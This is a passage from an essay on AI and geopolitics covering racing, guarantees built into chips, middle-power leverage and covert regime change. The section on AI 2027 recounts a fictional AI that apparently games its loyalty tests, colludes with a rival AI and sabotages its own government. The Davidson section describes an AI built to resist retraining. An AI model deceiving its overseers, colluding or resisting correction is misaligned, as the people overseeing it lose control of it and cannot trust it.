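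Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", in which each would prefer that nobody raced and would race only if it expected others to, as in the game when *c* is 3. This argument is strong against anyone who wants a decisive lead and thinks the race for it would be safe. It is weaker against a government that wants a modest advantage, which would frighten its rivals less. It also does not imply that a government should stop while its rivals race, because the best response to a racing rival in a trust dilemma is usually to race.

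Much therefore depends on whether governments could check each other's compliance. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to have few links with the rest of the economy. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two other contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need access to military and commercial secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for instance by running it on distinct hardware. Today's frontier models come from companies that sell them to the public, which fits Vaynman and Volpe's view better. A government project at its own guarded site, like China's in *AI 2027*, would be easier to tell apart from civilian AI.

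### Is a race under way, and would a faster one be safer?

Rendall and colleagues also fear a race but see several obstacles to preventive war. Leaders who have never seen superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. Sabotage might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if it could plainly see an intelligence explosion happening in a rival state. Taiwan adds to the danger, since the United States and China both need its chips and might fight over it anyway.

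They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. Neither country has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and the United States has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance "almost entirely" to people and organisations linked to the United States. Some of these people may believe the story, and technology companies also benefit from it. Mueller suggests that China might prefer to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy the work and apply it better. In that case, an attack would destroy the research China hoped to copy.

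Public behaviour is weak evidence about what a government is doing in secret, and China's plans could change. Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race may persuade China to start racing. If they are right that China has not started yet, the United States could reduce the danger considerably, even before any treaty, by changing what it says and does.

Sarah Kreps, in her own chapter of the collection, disagrees about speed. She thinks the period before AGI is the most dangerous, because governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got. Her precedent is 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that faster and more open progress would shorten this period, and that AGI itself might then help governments predict how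 their rivals would interpret actions such as a blockade or sanctions.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who also contributed to the collection, sees speed as a danger in itself. He writes that companies sometimes used to hold back a finished model for many months, but now usually give outside testers only days or weeks. Kreps assumes that governments will be able to see some signs of progress, such as test results and the computing power in use, but an intense race would give them more reason to hide both.

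The commitment problem is another reason to doubt that speed would help, so Kreps's argument supports openness more than haste. Better information can prevent a war that begins with a bluff or a mistake, but the two states in the earlier example already know everything and still fight, because the follower's share will fall from 0.7 to 0.1 in one step. If it fell only to 0.6, waiting would be worth up to 1.6 to the follower, compared with 1.4 for even a war that destroyed nothing.

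### Promising restraint

The leading state could try to remove its rivals' reasons to fear how it will use its power. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might convince other states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. They intend this reassurance to benefit the United States, which would suffer badly in a preventive war even if it won. They point out that the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces during the Cold War to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

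A promise is more convincing if breaking it would be penalized. The president could publicly commit the country to using AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty, so that a breach would damage its reputation. But the penalty has to exceed what the leader would gain by breaking its word. In the two-period example, a leader that had promised the follower 0.3 could give it only 0.1, so a penalty of less than 0.2 would not deter it. If AI made the later prize ten times as large, the gain from breaking the promise would grow to 2, and a penalty that looks severe today would be trivial. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem.

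An American promise of restraint also faces what has been called a type shift problem, because the people who made it may change their minds or leave office. Other governments might reasonably suspect that dominance would look more attractive to Americans once it was within reach. It is also unclear whether American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit.

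Because costs alone may be too weak, Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to overpower its adversaries. Their practical options include writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that specify how an AI system should behave, and changing the rules on who may authorise a war. Such measures would have to cover private companies as well as the armed forces, because rivals may see a company's AI as a sign of American state power, as Chinese military researchers did with AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program.

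Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have argued that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest partly agree. None of these measures would fully reassure governments that were certain the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it against them. But these governments are unlikely to be certain of either point, or even that such an advantage is possible, and they may expect to catch up later. Restraint might then need to make only a modest difference for a limited time. In the two-period example, a follower that saw a 50% chance of the power shift needed no further reassurance.

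### Guarantees built into chips

A physical limit on what the leader's AI can do would be harder to abandon than a promise. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose attaching a small processor to each powerful AI chip, inside a case that resists tampering. A country could use this processor to prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing and to make binding claims about what it would do in future. Rivals would then not have to take the country's word that it was keeping to an agreed limit.

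Both sides would have to trust the processor, although each might suspect the other of building in a hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the rivals could design it together and make each other justify every choice. If they distrust each other too much for that, each chip could carry two processors, one from each side, and shut down whenever the two disagree. Each side could also build the protective cases for the other's chips, since it would want those cases to be impossible to open. Using two processors might raise the added cost from 5% to 10% of the price of a chip.

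Inspectors would also check the finished devices. Suppose they examine one in every thousand closely enough to find any tampering. If a country has secretly added 1,000 altered chips, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. It would be over 99% for 5,000 altered chips but less than 10% for 100. Random checks are therefore good at exposing a large secret training project but poor at stopping theft, because a thief might need to tamper with only one device to remove a finished model from the protected system.

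Someone would also have to find the chips made without a guarantee, including the powerful ones already in use. Aarne and Petrie want an international register of chip factories and large data centres, with national intelligence agencies looking for violations. But a leader could still withdraw from the system and build unprotected chips. The guarantees would make that slow and conspicuous, giving the follower time to respond, but only if they are in place before the leader gets far ahead.

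### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

The United States and China have reached only limited agreement on AI. They were in contact about it in May 2026. After a summit in September, the United States announced an AI dialogue between the two countries and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to China, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November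 that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

The dialogue and the incident channel could prevent some misunderstandings. For example, if an American AI system broke into Chinese computers by accident, Washington could explain before Beijing concluded that an attack had begun. But neither measure limits what the leading state could do with a decisive advantage, so the commitment problem remains. An unwritten agreement on military decisions is also easy to deny or reinterpret. After Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2024, the White House did put in writing that both wanted humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but its account gave neither side a way to check the other's compliance.

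Rendall and colleagues think cooperation on safety research could succeed even if more ambitious plans fail. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so a government could publish methods for controlling AI without waiting for a treaty or inspections. Publishing them would carry some risk, because a rival that could rely on its AI to follow orders could also rely on it in a war.

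## What allies and middle powers could do

The 2026 talks between the United States and China left out about 190 other countries. None of them is likely to lead in AI, and few could stop a state that did. They could side with the leader, resist it together, or try to become so useful that it would not want to lose them.

### When states balance and when they join the strongest

Waltz expected states to balance against the strongest state. Stephen Walt, another realist, argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that they balance against threats, and that strength is only one part of a threat. A strong state is more threatening if it is close by, if its forces are good at attacking, and if its intentions seem aggressive. Walt studied alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 and found much more balancing than bandwagoning. He expected bandwagoning mainly from weak states with no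 allies to turn to, and late in wars, once the winner was clear.

After 1991, hardly any state built up its forces or formed an alliance against the United States. NATO gained members, and Japan and South Korea kept their American bases. William Wohlforth, in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), explained this partly by the size of the American lead. No plausible coalition could have matched the United States, so trying would have been expensive and dangerous. Geography also discouraged challengers, because the United States is an ocean away from the other great powers, while they are close to one another. Any of them that armed itself heavily enough to challenge the Americans would have alarmed its neighbours first.

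If one state had an AI lead, other states would find their distance from it less reassuring, because a cyberattack can cross an ocean as easily as a border. That should encourage them to balance against the leader. But a large enough lead would make balancing hopeless, as Wohlforth thought it was in the 1990s. States are therefore most likely to resist when the lead is large enough to frighten them but small enough that a coalition could make a difference.

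The strategies below work differently depending on how far ahead the leader is. If the lead is small, other countries are months behind and can buy or copy most of what they need. If it is large, they are years behind, but the leader still depends on foreign chips, machines or materials. If it is decisive, the leader can impose its will on other countries and no longer needs their help.

### What allies would have left to offer

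During the Cold War, the United States protected its allies partly because it needed their workers, markets, bases and troops. AI could make most of these less valuable. Suppose an ally produces 5% of the alliance's output. If the leader's economy grows tenfold while the ally's stays the same size, the ally's share falls to about 0.5%. Drones could replace its troops. Bases and minerals would probably keep their value longest, because AI cannot change an ally's location or create ore deposits.

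In *Import Imperatives*, Anton Leicht argues that middle powers are very unlikely to build frontier AI themselves and should concentrate on securing imports. He expects most buyers to get the risks of AI without many of the benefits. AI-driven cyberattacks will reach them whether or not they have good AI of their own. Foreign AI may also displace their workers, which would reduce their governments' income from taxes on wages, while much of the profit goes abroad. Because the benefits depend on continued access, Leicht thinks that even if Europeans became richer, they might be unable to refuse an American demand for land or a military base.

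A government can quickly cut off foreign access to its country's AI models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Because Americans lost access too, a long ban would be unpopular unless companies found a way to identify foreign users.

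Davidson argues in an essay for Forethought that the makers of general-purpose technologies often keep only a small part of the gains, especially if they compete on price, and that most of the factories and workers AI needs are outside the United States. Leicht's outcome is therefore likely only if the leader withholds its AI, its companies stop competing, or the leader learns to do without foreign factories.

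### Siding with a superpower

An ally that makes the "Vassal's Wager" on a superpower needs that superpower to be the first to build overwhelmingly powerful AI, keep control of it, avoid a devastating war and then respect the ally's sovereignty. Amadori and colleagues point out that the ally would have no recourse if the superpower did not respect its sovereignty.

War and uncontrolled AI would threaten a neutral country as well. Siding with a superpower mainly changes how the winner treats the country, and perhaps who wins. Suppose the United States has a 60% chance of winning the race. If it wins, an American ally has an 80% chance of staying independent and a neutral country has a 60% chance. If China wins, the ally's chance is 20% and the neutral country's is still 60%. Overall, the ally has a 56% chance of staying independent (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2), slightly worse than the neutral country's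 60%. But if the ally's help raises the American chance of winning to 75%, the ally's own chance rises to 65%. These numbers are invented, but the example suggests that taking a side makes more sense for a country such as Taiwan, whose choice might decide the race, than for one whose choice would not affect who wins.

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Chatham House, 2026) recommends four approaches: specialising in part of the supply chain, sharing resources with other countries, hedging among suppliers, and aligning with a leading power. Its main example of alignment is the United Arab Emirates, the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American programme to build giant data centres. The Emirates gave up the aim of full technological independence in return for advanced models and investment. Chatham House considers them a valued partner rather than a vassal, because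 they had money, energy and a useful location to bargain with. It advises countries that align to get the terms in writing and keep enough expertise to leave. These precautions would help against a leader that still wanted something from its ally, but they would not restrain one with a decisive lead.

### Bargaining while the leader still needs help

Davidson argues that middle powers should demand frontier AI now, while the United States needs their help to stay ahead of China. They should ask for the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. In return, they could build data centres, invest in AI companies and support American foreign policy. Davidson sees China as their only alternative if the United States refuses, so they would have to be willing to sell it the chips and chipmaking equipment they now sell to the Americans. He admits that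 this is far outside what governments currently consider.

An access deal might not survive superintelligence, because the United States could then stop needing its allies. Davidson suggests giving allies "kill switches" that could destroy American data centres if Washington cut off their access. The United States would have to make itself vulnerable deliberately, which Mueller thinks would be hard to arrange even to reassure rivals.

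The second stage of Davidson's plan is to design superintelligence that refuses to help any government crush the middle powers. The United States could still become far richer than everyone else, but it could not use its AI to conquer them. For the guarantee to be binding, the AI would have to keep refusing even if the American government tried to retrain it, replace it or bomb its data centres. The United States would in effect have handed military power to a machine permanently. Outsiders would also struggle to verify that the guarantee would hold, a task Davidson compares to predicting who would win a civil war.

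Leicht prefers deals with companies to deals with the US government, because an unrelated dispute could wreck a treaty. A country could rent data centres to an American AI company on condition that every model the company sells in the United States is also on sale in that country. With money at stake, the company would lobby Washington for an exemption from any ban on foreign sales. But the June directive showed that a company must still obey its government, even when it wants to sell abroad.

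### The Netherlands and its lithography machines

The best test of a middle power's leverage so far involves the Dutch company ASML, whose lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which chipmakers use for the most advanced chips. It also dominates the market for immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which are mostly used for less advanced ones. EUV machines are extremely hard to copy. A laser hits 50,000 droplets of tin a second, twice each, to produce the light, and only the German company Zeiss can make the mirrors that direct it.

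From 2022 to 2024, the United States pressed the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling its better DUV machines to China. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan interviewed senior former officials from both governments about the negotiations.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts exports of its own chipmaking equipment to China and asks its allies to follow |
| January 2023 | The two governments make an unpublished deal on DUV machines |
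| June 2023 | The Netherlands introduces export licences for ASML's most advanced DUV machines |
| October 2023 | The United States claims control over some older ASML models if they contain any American parts |
| September 2024 | The Netherlands adopts matching controls, and the United States gives up its claim over those models |

The Dutch may have won less from the delays than it first appears. ASML went on shipping machines, and China's share of its sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, but the Dutch and American governments had agreed the timetable in advance. The Dutch also cancelled some licences in January 2024 after the Americans noticed how many machines were leaving.

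The United States could have imposed its own controls from the start, because it claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology. ASML's EUV machines use light sources from San Diego and are made under a licence from the US Department of Energy. One former official called the American rule a "pistol on the table". The Biden administration didn't use it sooner mainly because it wanted its allies to cooperate willingly. None of the former American officials cited fear of Dutch retaliation.

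Dylan concludes that a bottleneck gives a country real leverage only if the leading power cannot easily replace what the country supplies, cutting off the supply would hurt the leading power more than the country, and the country can withstand retaliation, including in finance and defence. The Netherlands clearly met only the first of these conditions.

This is good evidence about ordinary disputes between allies but weaker evidence about a decisive AI lead. The Dutch were protecting export income and never threatened to cut off American chipmakers. A government that expected to lose its independence might accept much greater damage, as Fearon expects a state fighting for survival to outbid a stronger one.

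An embargo on EUV machines would work slowly. ASML makes about 70 a year. If chipmakers already had 300, a year without deliveries would leave them with 300 instead of 370, or 19% fewer than planned, and AI chips already in data centres would keep running. Withdrawing ASML's engineers would have a faster effect, because the machines need constant expert maintenance, but it would first hurt Taiwan and South Korea, where ASML's largest customers are. The Netherlands would therefore have to act a year or more in advance, when the danger might still seem remote.

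#### How long the leverage could last

China is trying harder than any other country to replace ASML. In October 2026, the Chinese start-up Langdao Silex unveiled an EUV light source and promised a commercial version in three to five years. The unveiled source produces 15 watts (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*), while ASML's machines use hundreds. Experts doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*).

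China has got further with DUV. In July, *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun mass-producing immersion machines. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project had forecast that China would not make them on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. That forecast could still be right, because James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts Chinese production at five machines a year and ASML's at 130.

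Amadori and colleagues expect either superpower to be able to build its own chip supply chain in "a handful of years". AI could speed up part of this work. Suppose replacing ASML would take ten years, half for design and half for building and testing. If AI made only the design work ten times faster, the project would still take five and a half years. Five to ten years is therefore a reasonable guess for how long the Dutch position will last. It would end earlier if someone found a way to make advanced chips without EUV, or if a state reached superintelligence with the chips it already had.

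A country can also lose its control over a bottleneck by using it. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of Japan, whose 2019 restrictions on exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea pushed the Koreans to develop their own supply.

The United States is now putting more pressure on the Dutch. A bill called the MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones (EconoTimes, 2026, *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access*). Allies that refused would face US restrictions. The bill would also stop ASML from servicing machines already in China, which will provide about 20% of ASML's sales this year. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that his country "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister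 hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, citing Reuters, reports that Sjoerdsma is working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill, and would consider countermeasures with the EU if it passed (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*). The EU could withstand American retaliation much better than the Netherlands could alone.

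### Pooling resources and hedging among suppliers

Middle powers could pool their money and skills to make themselves harder to isolate. Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea cooperate on AI for factories, power grids, hospitals and railways, where buyers care about who legally controls a system as well as its price. Governments could create a market by promising to buy the resulting systems. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, far more than anyone proposes to give them for AI research.

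A more ambitious group could try to build a frontier model, though Leicht does not expect this to happen. Leicht estimates that it would cost $500 billion over four years and need about 3 million of Nvidia's best chips. The G7 members other than the United States could afford it, but their treasuries would have to borrow for a project with no obvious way to earn the money back. The United States could also refuse to sell them the chips, or cut off the American coding agents their engineers would need at first.

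The organisation of such a project would matter as much as the money. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had orders from customers and a company responsible for delivering the aircraft, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that had neither and never produced a competitor to the big American providers.

A cheaper option is to hedge by buying from several foreign suppliers and building domestic systems only where independence matters most. Japan, for example, uses American cloud services and Nvidia chips while paying for Japanese-language models for government work. Chatham House thinks hedging suits technically skilled countries that face no urgent military threat, though it warns that all the suppliers may become suspicious. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), which studies South Korea, Singapore and India, finds that such countries also gain influence by delaying commitments, aligning only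 on some issues, and mediating when the major powers disagree about AI rules.

### A coalition to prevent superintelligence

The group that coined the term "Vassal's Wager" would prefer middle powers to stop the race. It has drafted an international agreement under which members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. Penalties would increase as a non-member pursued more dangerous research, from targeted sanctions to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right to defend themselves.

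The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for 20% of the world's output and 20% of its population. The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and South Korea together have about 28% of output at market exchange rates but only about 9% of the population. They would therefore need India or several other large developing countries to join. Those countries may worry more about being denied AI than about someone building too much of it.

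The coalition could hurt a superpower because its members run parts of the chip supply chain that neither superpower can yet replace. If one superpower joined, the other would be badly isolated. But the United States could threaten members one at a time, and each would be tempted to leave in return for better treatment. The drafters also concede that sanctions may fail once a superpower thinks total victory is close. Some middle powers have nuclear weapons, but Amadori and colleagues consider nuclear threats an unreliable way to stop AI research. The red line would be vague, and a government could carry out the threat only once.

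### The strategies against leads of different sizes

| Strategy | Small lead | Large lead | Decisive lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siding with a superpower | Good access, and the ally can still change sides | Access lasts while the ally has something the leader wants | Everything depends on the leader's goodwill |
| Bargaining for access | Most leverage, least urgency | Urgent, with leverage shrinking | Too late, unless earlier terms bind the AI itself |
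| Controlling a bottleneck | High profits and some influence | Most valuable, if the country can survive retaliation | Little value, because the leader can replace it or do without |
| Pooling resources | Keeps useful industries and skills at home | Slows the loss of independence | No protection |
| Hedging among suppliers | Works well | Works if a second supplier is close behind | Only one supplier matters |
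| Coalition against superintelligence | Time to organise, but little sense of danger | Sanctions could still hurt | Too late |

Most of these strategies are easiest to start before governments see much reason to. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht argues that middle powers do not understand how fast AI is advancing. He fears that their mistakes could make them dependent on America's adversaries or give them a reason to obstruct AI progress everywhere.

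### What governments are doing

So far, most American allies have sided with the United States. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure AI supply chains, has 24 signatories, including Japan and South Korea. The EU joined in late June 2026 after France dropped its initial opposition. This looks more like bandwagoning with the leading state than balancing against it, although many members also want protection from Chinese pressure over minerals.

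The United States may be about to make hedging harder. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter warning countries that they could not belong to both Pax Silica and "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. The likely target was a Chinese AI organisation launched in July. Kazakhstan had joined it and had also signed Pax Silica. Brookings points out that the wording could also cover a group formed by Europe, Japan and South Korea. Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would send the letter.

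Many governments are also spending on "sovereign AI", which Chatham House defines as a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its own interests. In June, Canada made it part of a national AI strategy worth C$2.3 billion, according to SCMP. South Korea produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. Japan's Noetra project, which has 44 investors, is developing models for robots and factories. It plans to run them on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it will still depend on American permission.

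The EU has offered up to €10 billion of public money for as many as seven AI "gigafactories", while five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. Brause and Mulani's *Visions of Sovereign AI* rates 12 countries and blocs and finds only the United States and China fully sovereign. It places the Netherlands in the next group, with South Korea, Japan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

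Britain plans to seek an international agreement on AI before introducing an AI law of its own, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to secure this agreement, the "Manchester Compact". EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that it would call for humans to be able to intervene in AI systems, developers to report incidents, and independent safety checks.

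*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) stresses that the compact needs both superpowers. They may easily accept the principle of human control, since both endorsed some version of it after their talks in Shenzhen. Independent checks would be harder to agree on, because they could expose military and commercial secrets. The reports and checks could be the most useful part for middle powers, which would learn more about what the leader's AI can do. The compact would not limit how far ahead the leader could get, or how the leader used an AI that obeyed it perfectly.

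### Could open models keep most states independent?

Some people think middle powers have little to fear because good AI will be cheap and widely available. Once a country has downloaded an open-weight model, no government can take it back. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that models close to the best are good enough for the great majority of uses, including manufacturing, health care and shipping, but not for certain military ones. On this view, a country should worry less about who has the best model than about whether its own hospitals and factories use AI well. This fits Ding's account of how earlier technologies changed the balance of power.

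The current gap supports this argument. If open models trail by four to seven months, a country that relies on them has better AI than anyone had a year ago. Brookings adds that near-frontier Chinese models are so cheap that middle powers have little commercial reason to build their own general-purpose models. As long as the gap stays this small, Leicht's fear of losing access seems overstated for ordinary business.

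He expects it to grow, because followers will have less to copy if American companies keep their best models to themselves. Chinese companies release many of the best open models and could stop, either to make more money or because Beijing told them to. A country that had already downloaded a model could keep using it if it had the chips to run it, but it would have no source of better versions.

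A second-best model is less useful for security than for everyday work, because an attacker may have the best one. Kimi K3 was also much weaker at hacking than its general ranking suggested. Brookings recommends keeping open models as a fallback in case a foreign supplier cuts off access. These models might keep a country's hospitals and offices working through an embargo, but the country could not rely on them to protect its government if the leading state used much better AI to spy on it or undermine it.

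## Covert overthrow of governments

A state with much better AI than its rivals might use it to secretly replace their governments, which could give it control of those countries without a war. The leading state could also fall to a secret takeover. If a small group seized its government, or one of its AI companies became stronger than the government, that group or company would inherit the state's lead over the rest of the world. Historians have documented many secret attempts to overthrow foreign governments, and researchers have measured how well AI persuades people, but nobody has tested whether AI can make an overthrow succeed.

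### The fall of the Chinese government in *AI 2027*

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* describes such an overthrow. In February 2028, America's AI offers the president several strategies, and he chooses to build up enough of an advantage to crush China militarily or destroy it from the inside. When the two countries' AI systems divide up space that July, China's DeepCent-2 also agrees to let America's Safer-4 turn China into an American puppet state in return for an extra few percent of the resources. American diplomats have already warned China that DeepCent-2 is probably disloyal. DeepCent-2 passed the tests China then ran, but it may have been in charge of security at the data centres where they took place.

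In one ending of the scenario *AI 2027*, surprisingly large pro-democracy protests break out in China around 2030. The government's own AI systems sabotage its efforts to suppress them, and the protests grow into a bloodless coup, supported by drones and followed by elections. American and Chinese AI systems have been planning this together for years. Similar events follow in other countries.

The story never shows an American ordering the coup. The AI systems plan it, though the White House knows from the terms of the bargain that an overthrow is possible. The story also leaves unclear how free the new China is. The coup leads to elections, but the bargain allows for a puppet state, and the world government that follows is obviously under American control.

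This overthrow works because China has put AI into its army and administration, and that AI is disloyal. The Americans don't have to bribe generals, because the AI is their partner and already runs the systems the generals depend on. A government that kept AI out of its security forces would be harder to overthrow in this way, although it might lose an arms race. The passage illustrates a mechanism but is weak evidence that it would work, because by this point it rests on guesses about the strategies of systems far cleverer than humans.

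### The American record in the Cold War

*Covert Regime Change* (2018), by the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke, lists 64 covert and 6 overt attempts by the United States to replace foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. These figures come from *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021), a set of scholarly reviews of the book; DW gives a total of 72. Of the covert attempts, 25 (39%) replaced the target government and 39 failed. America's role in most of the failures did not stay secret, according to a passage quoted by the Mises Institute. War on the Rocks adds that many operations had damaging consequences that nobody had expected.

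The United States was most likely to succeed against weak democracies that were already its allies. Its overall success rate therefore probably overstates the chance of bringing down a strong, hostile government such as China's.

Replacing a government often achieved little. Over the next ten years, the new governments were just as likely to have a military dispute with the United States as governments it had left alone, and no more likely to vote with it at the United Nations. Governments that survived an attempt became more hostile. Civil war and mass killing were more common in the targeted countries, especially where the attempt had failed. Some of these countries may have had such problems anyway, since the United States targeted countries with which it had long-running disagreements. But Ryan Grauer, one of the reviewers, suggests that a successful operation might disappoint because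 a new leader inherits the old one's neighbours and security problems, and so may end up with similar policies.

For *Catastrophic Success* (2021), Alexander Downes studied about 120 regime changes that foreign powers imposed between 1816 and 2008. They tended to lead to civil war, the violent or irregular removal of the new leader, or conflict with the country that had intervened. According to a review published by PRIO, a Norwegian peace research institute, the results were worst when the intervener changed only the leader, especially if the army fell apart or the new leader's foreign sponsor and own people wanted different things. Downes's Institute for Security and Conflict Studies notes that imposing a new regime did not make later conflict with the intervener less likely. All these interventions had succeeded in changing the regime, so AI that only made coups more likely to succeed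 would produce more such cases without solving the problems that followed.

The United States now sometimes seeks regime change openly. About an hour after the first American and Israeli missiles struck Iran in 2026, President Trump called on Iranians to seize control of their destiny, Fortune (2026) reports. In *The Regime Change Temptation in Venezuela*, Downes and O'Rourke warned that an American attempt to overthrow Nicolás Maduro would end badly and doubted that threats or air strikes would make him flee. American forces abducted him instead, and by April 2026 the government he left behind was largely obeying Washington, according to IPS's *Regime Change* (2026), an opinion article. A much stronger state may be able to make a weak one obey without secrecy and without replacing most of its government. However, a few months of obedience does not establish that this will last, and the approach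 might not work against a state with nuclear weapons, which Venezuela lacks.

### Interference in elections

Helping a preferred candidate to win is a milder way to change a government. *Does foreign meddling in elections matter?* summarises the political scientist Dov Levin's study of 117 such interventions by the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia between 1946 and 2000. They affected about one in nine competitive elections for national leaders, and on average they raised the favoured side's share of the vote by about 3%. Open interference worked significantly better than secret interference.

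In Yugoslavia's 2000 election, the United States publicly promised to lift sanctions if Slobodan Milosevic lost power. His opponent, Vojislav Kostunica, won outright in the first round with 51.7% of the vote. Levin estimates that without American help the race would have been close, at 43.4% to 46.5%, and that Milosevic could then probably have stolen the election. A state cannot make voters such an offer in secret. A state with a large AI lead might similarly gain more by publicly promising a country access to its AI than by running a secret campaign there.

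Most interference also depended on help from inside the country. Levin has called most interventions "inside jobs", according to the Ralph Bunche Institute. He told E-International Relations that great powers usually know too little about another country's politics to have a decent chance of success without guidance from local politicians, and that they do not try if they cannot find such a partner.

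### Which causes of failure could AI remove?

AI seems most likely to help by improving poor intelligence. It can translate and sort intercepted messages far faster than human analysts and might supply some of the local knowledge that once had to come from a partner. But it cannot read a plan that an official has never written down or spoken aloud, and a government that suspects an operation can feed it false information.

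AI could make a covert overthrow either less or more likely to be exposed. It could do the work of many people, any of whom might have talked. But the target's investigators would have AI too, and an operation that uses a company's AI leaves records with that company.

Finding reliable partners is harder to automate. O'Rourke argues that the United States attempted regime change only where it saw a plausible domestic alternative to the government. AI could help choose and advise these partners, but once in power they would have their own interests. AI could replace them only if the target state had already handed its security forces to AI systems that the attacker could corrupt, as China does in *AI 2027*.

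After the overthrow, a new ruler might use AI surveillance and robots to hold power with very little popular support. But AI might also make resistance fiercer, as Weisiger expects. No direct evidence supports either claim.

If AI improved intelligence and secrecy but didn't help find reliable partners, many covert operations could still fail. As a rough illustration, suppose an operation succeeds only if it has good intelligence, stays secret long enough and finds a reliable partner. If each has an independent 73% chance, the operation succeeds 39% of the time, which is O'Rourke's rate. If AI raised the first two chances to 95% but left the third unchanged, the success rate would rise to 66%.

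That would be a great improvement for a state trying to bring down one rival, but it would not be enough to control the world. If the leader is one of the nine nuclear powers, it would have to replace the governments of the other eight. With a 66% chance against each, it would replace all eight only about 4% of the time. Even with a 95% chance against each, it would fail against at least one about a third of the time. The first operation to be exposed would also warn the remaining governments.

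### How well AI persuades people

An overthrow could depend on changing public opinion or bringing crowds into the streets. Three recent papers have measured how well AI can change people's political views or persuade them to take political action: *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), and *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). Each compared people an AI had tried to persuade with a control group, whose members had other conversations or none.

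| What the AI did | Participants | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Argued openly for a political opinion (2025) | 76,977 British adults in all | Moved opinion about 9 to 12 points out of 100, for the most advanced models |
| Argued openly for signing a real petition (April 2026) | 14,779 British adults, in two experiments | 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more people signed |
| Argued openly about a universal basic income, once (November 2026) | Part of a group of 3,160 American voters | Moved support by 21 percentage points |
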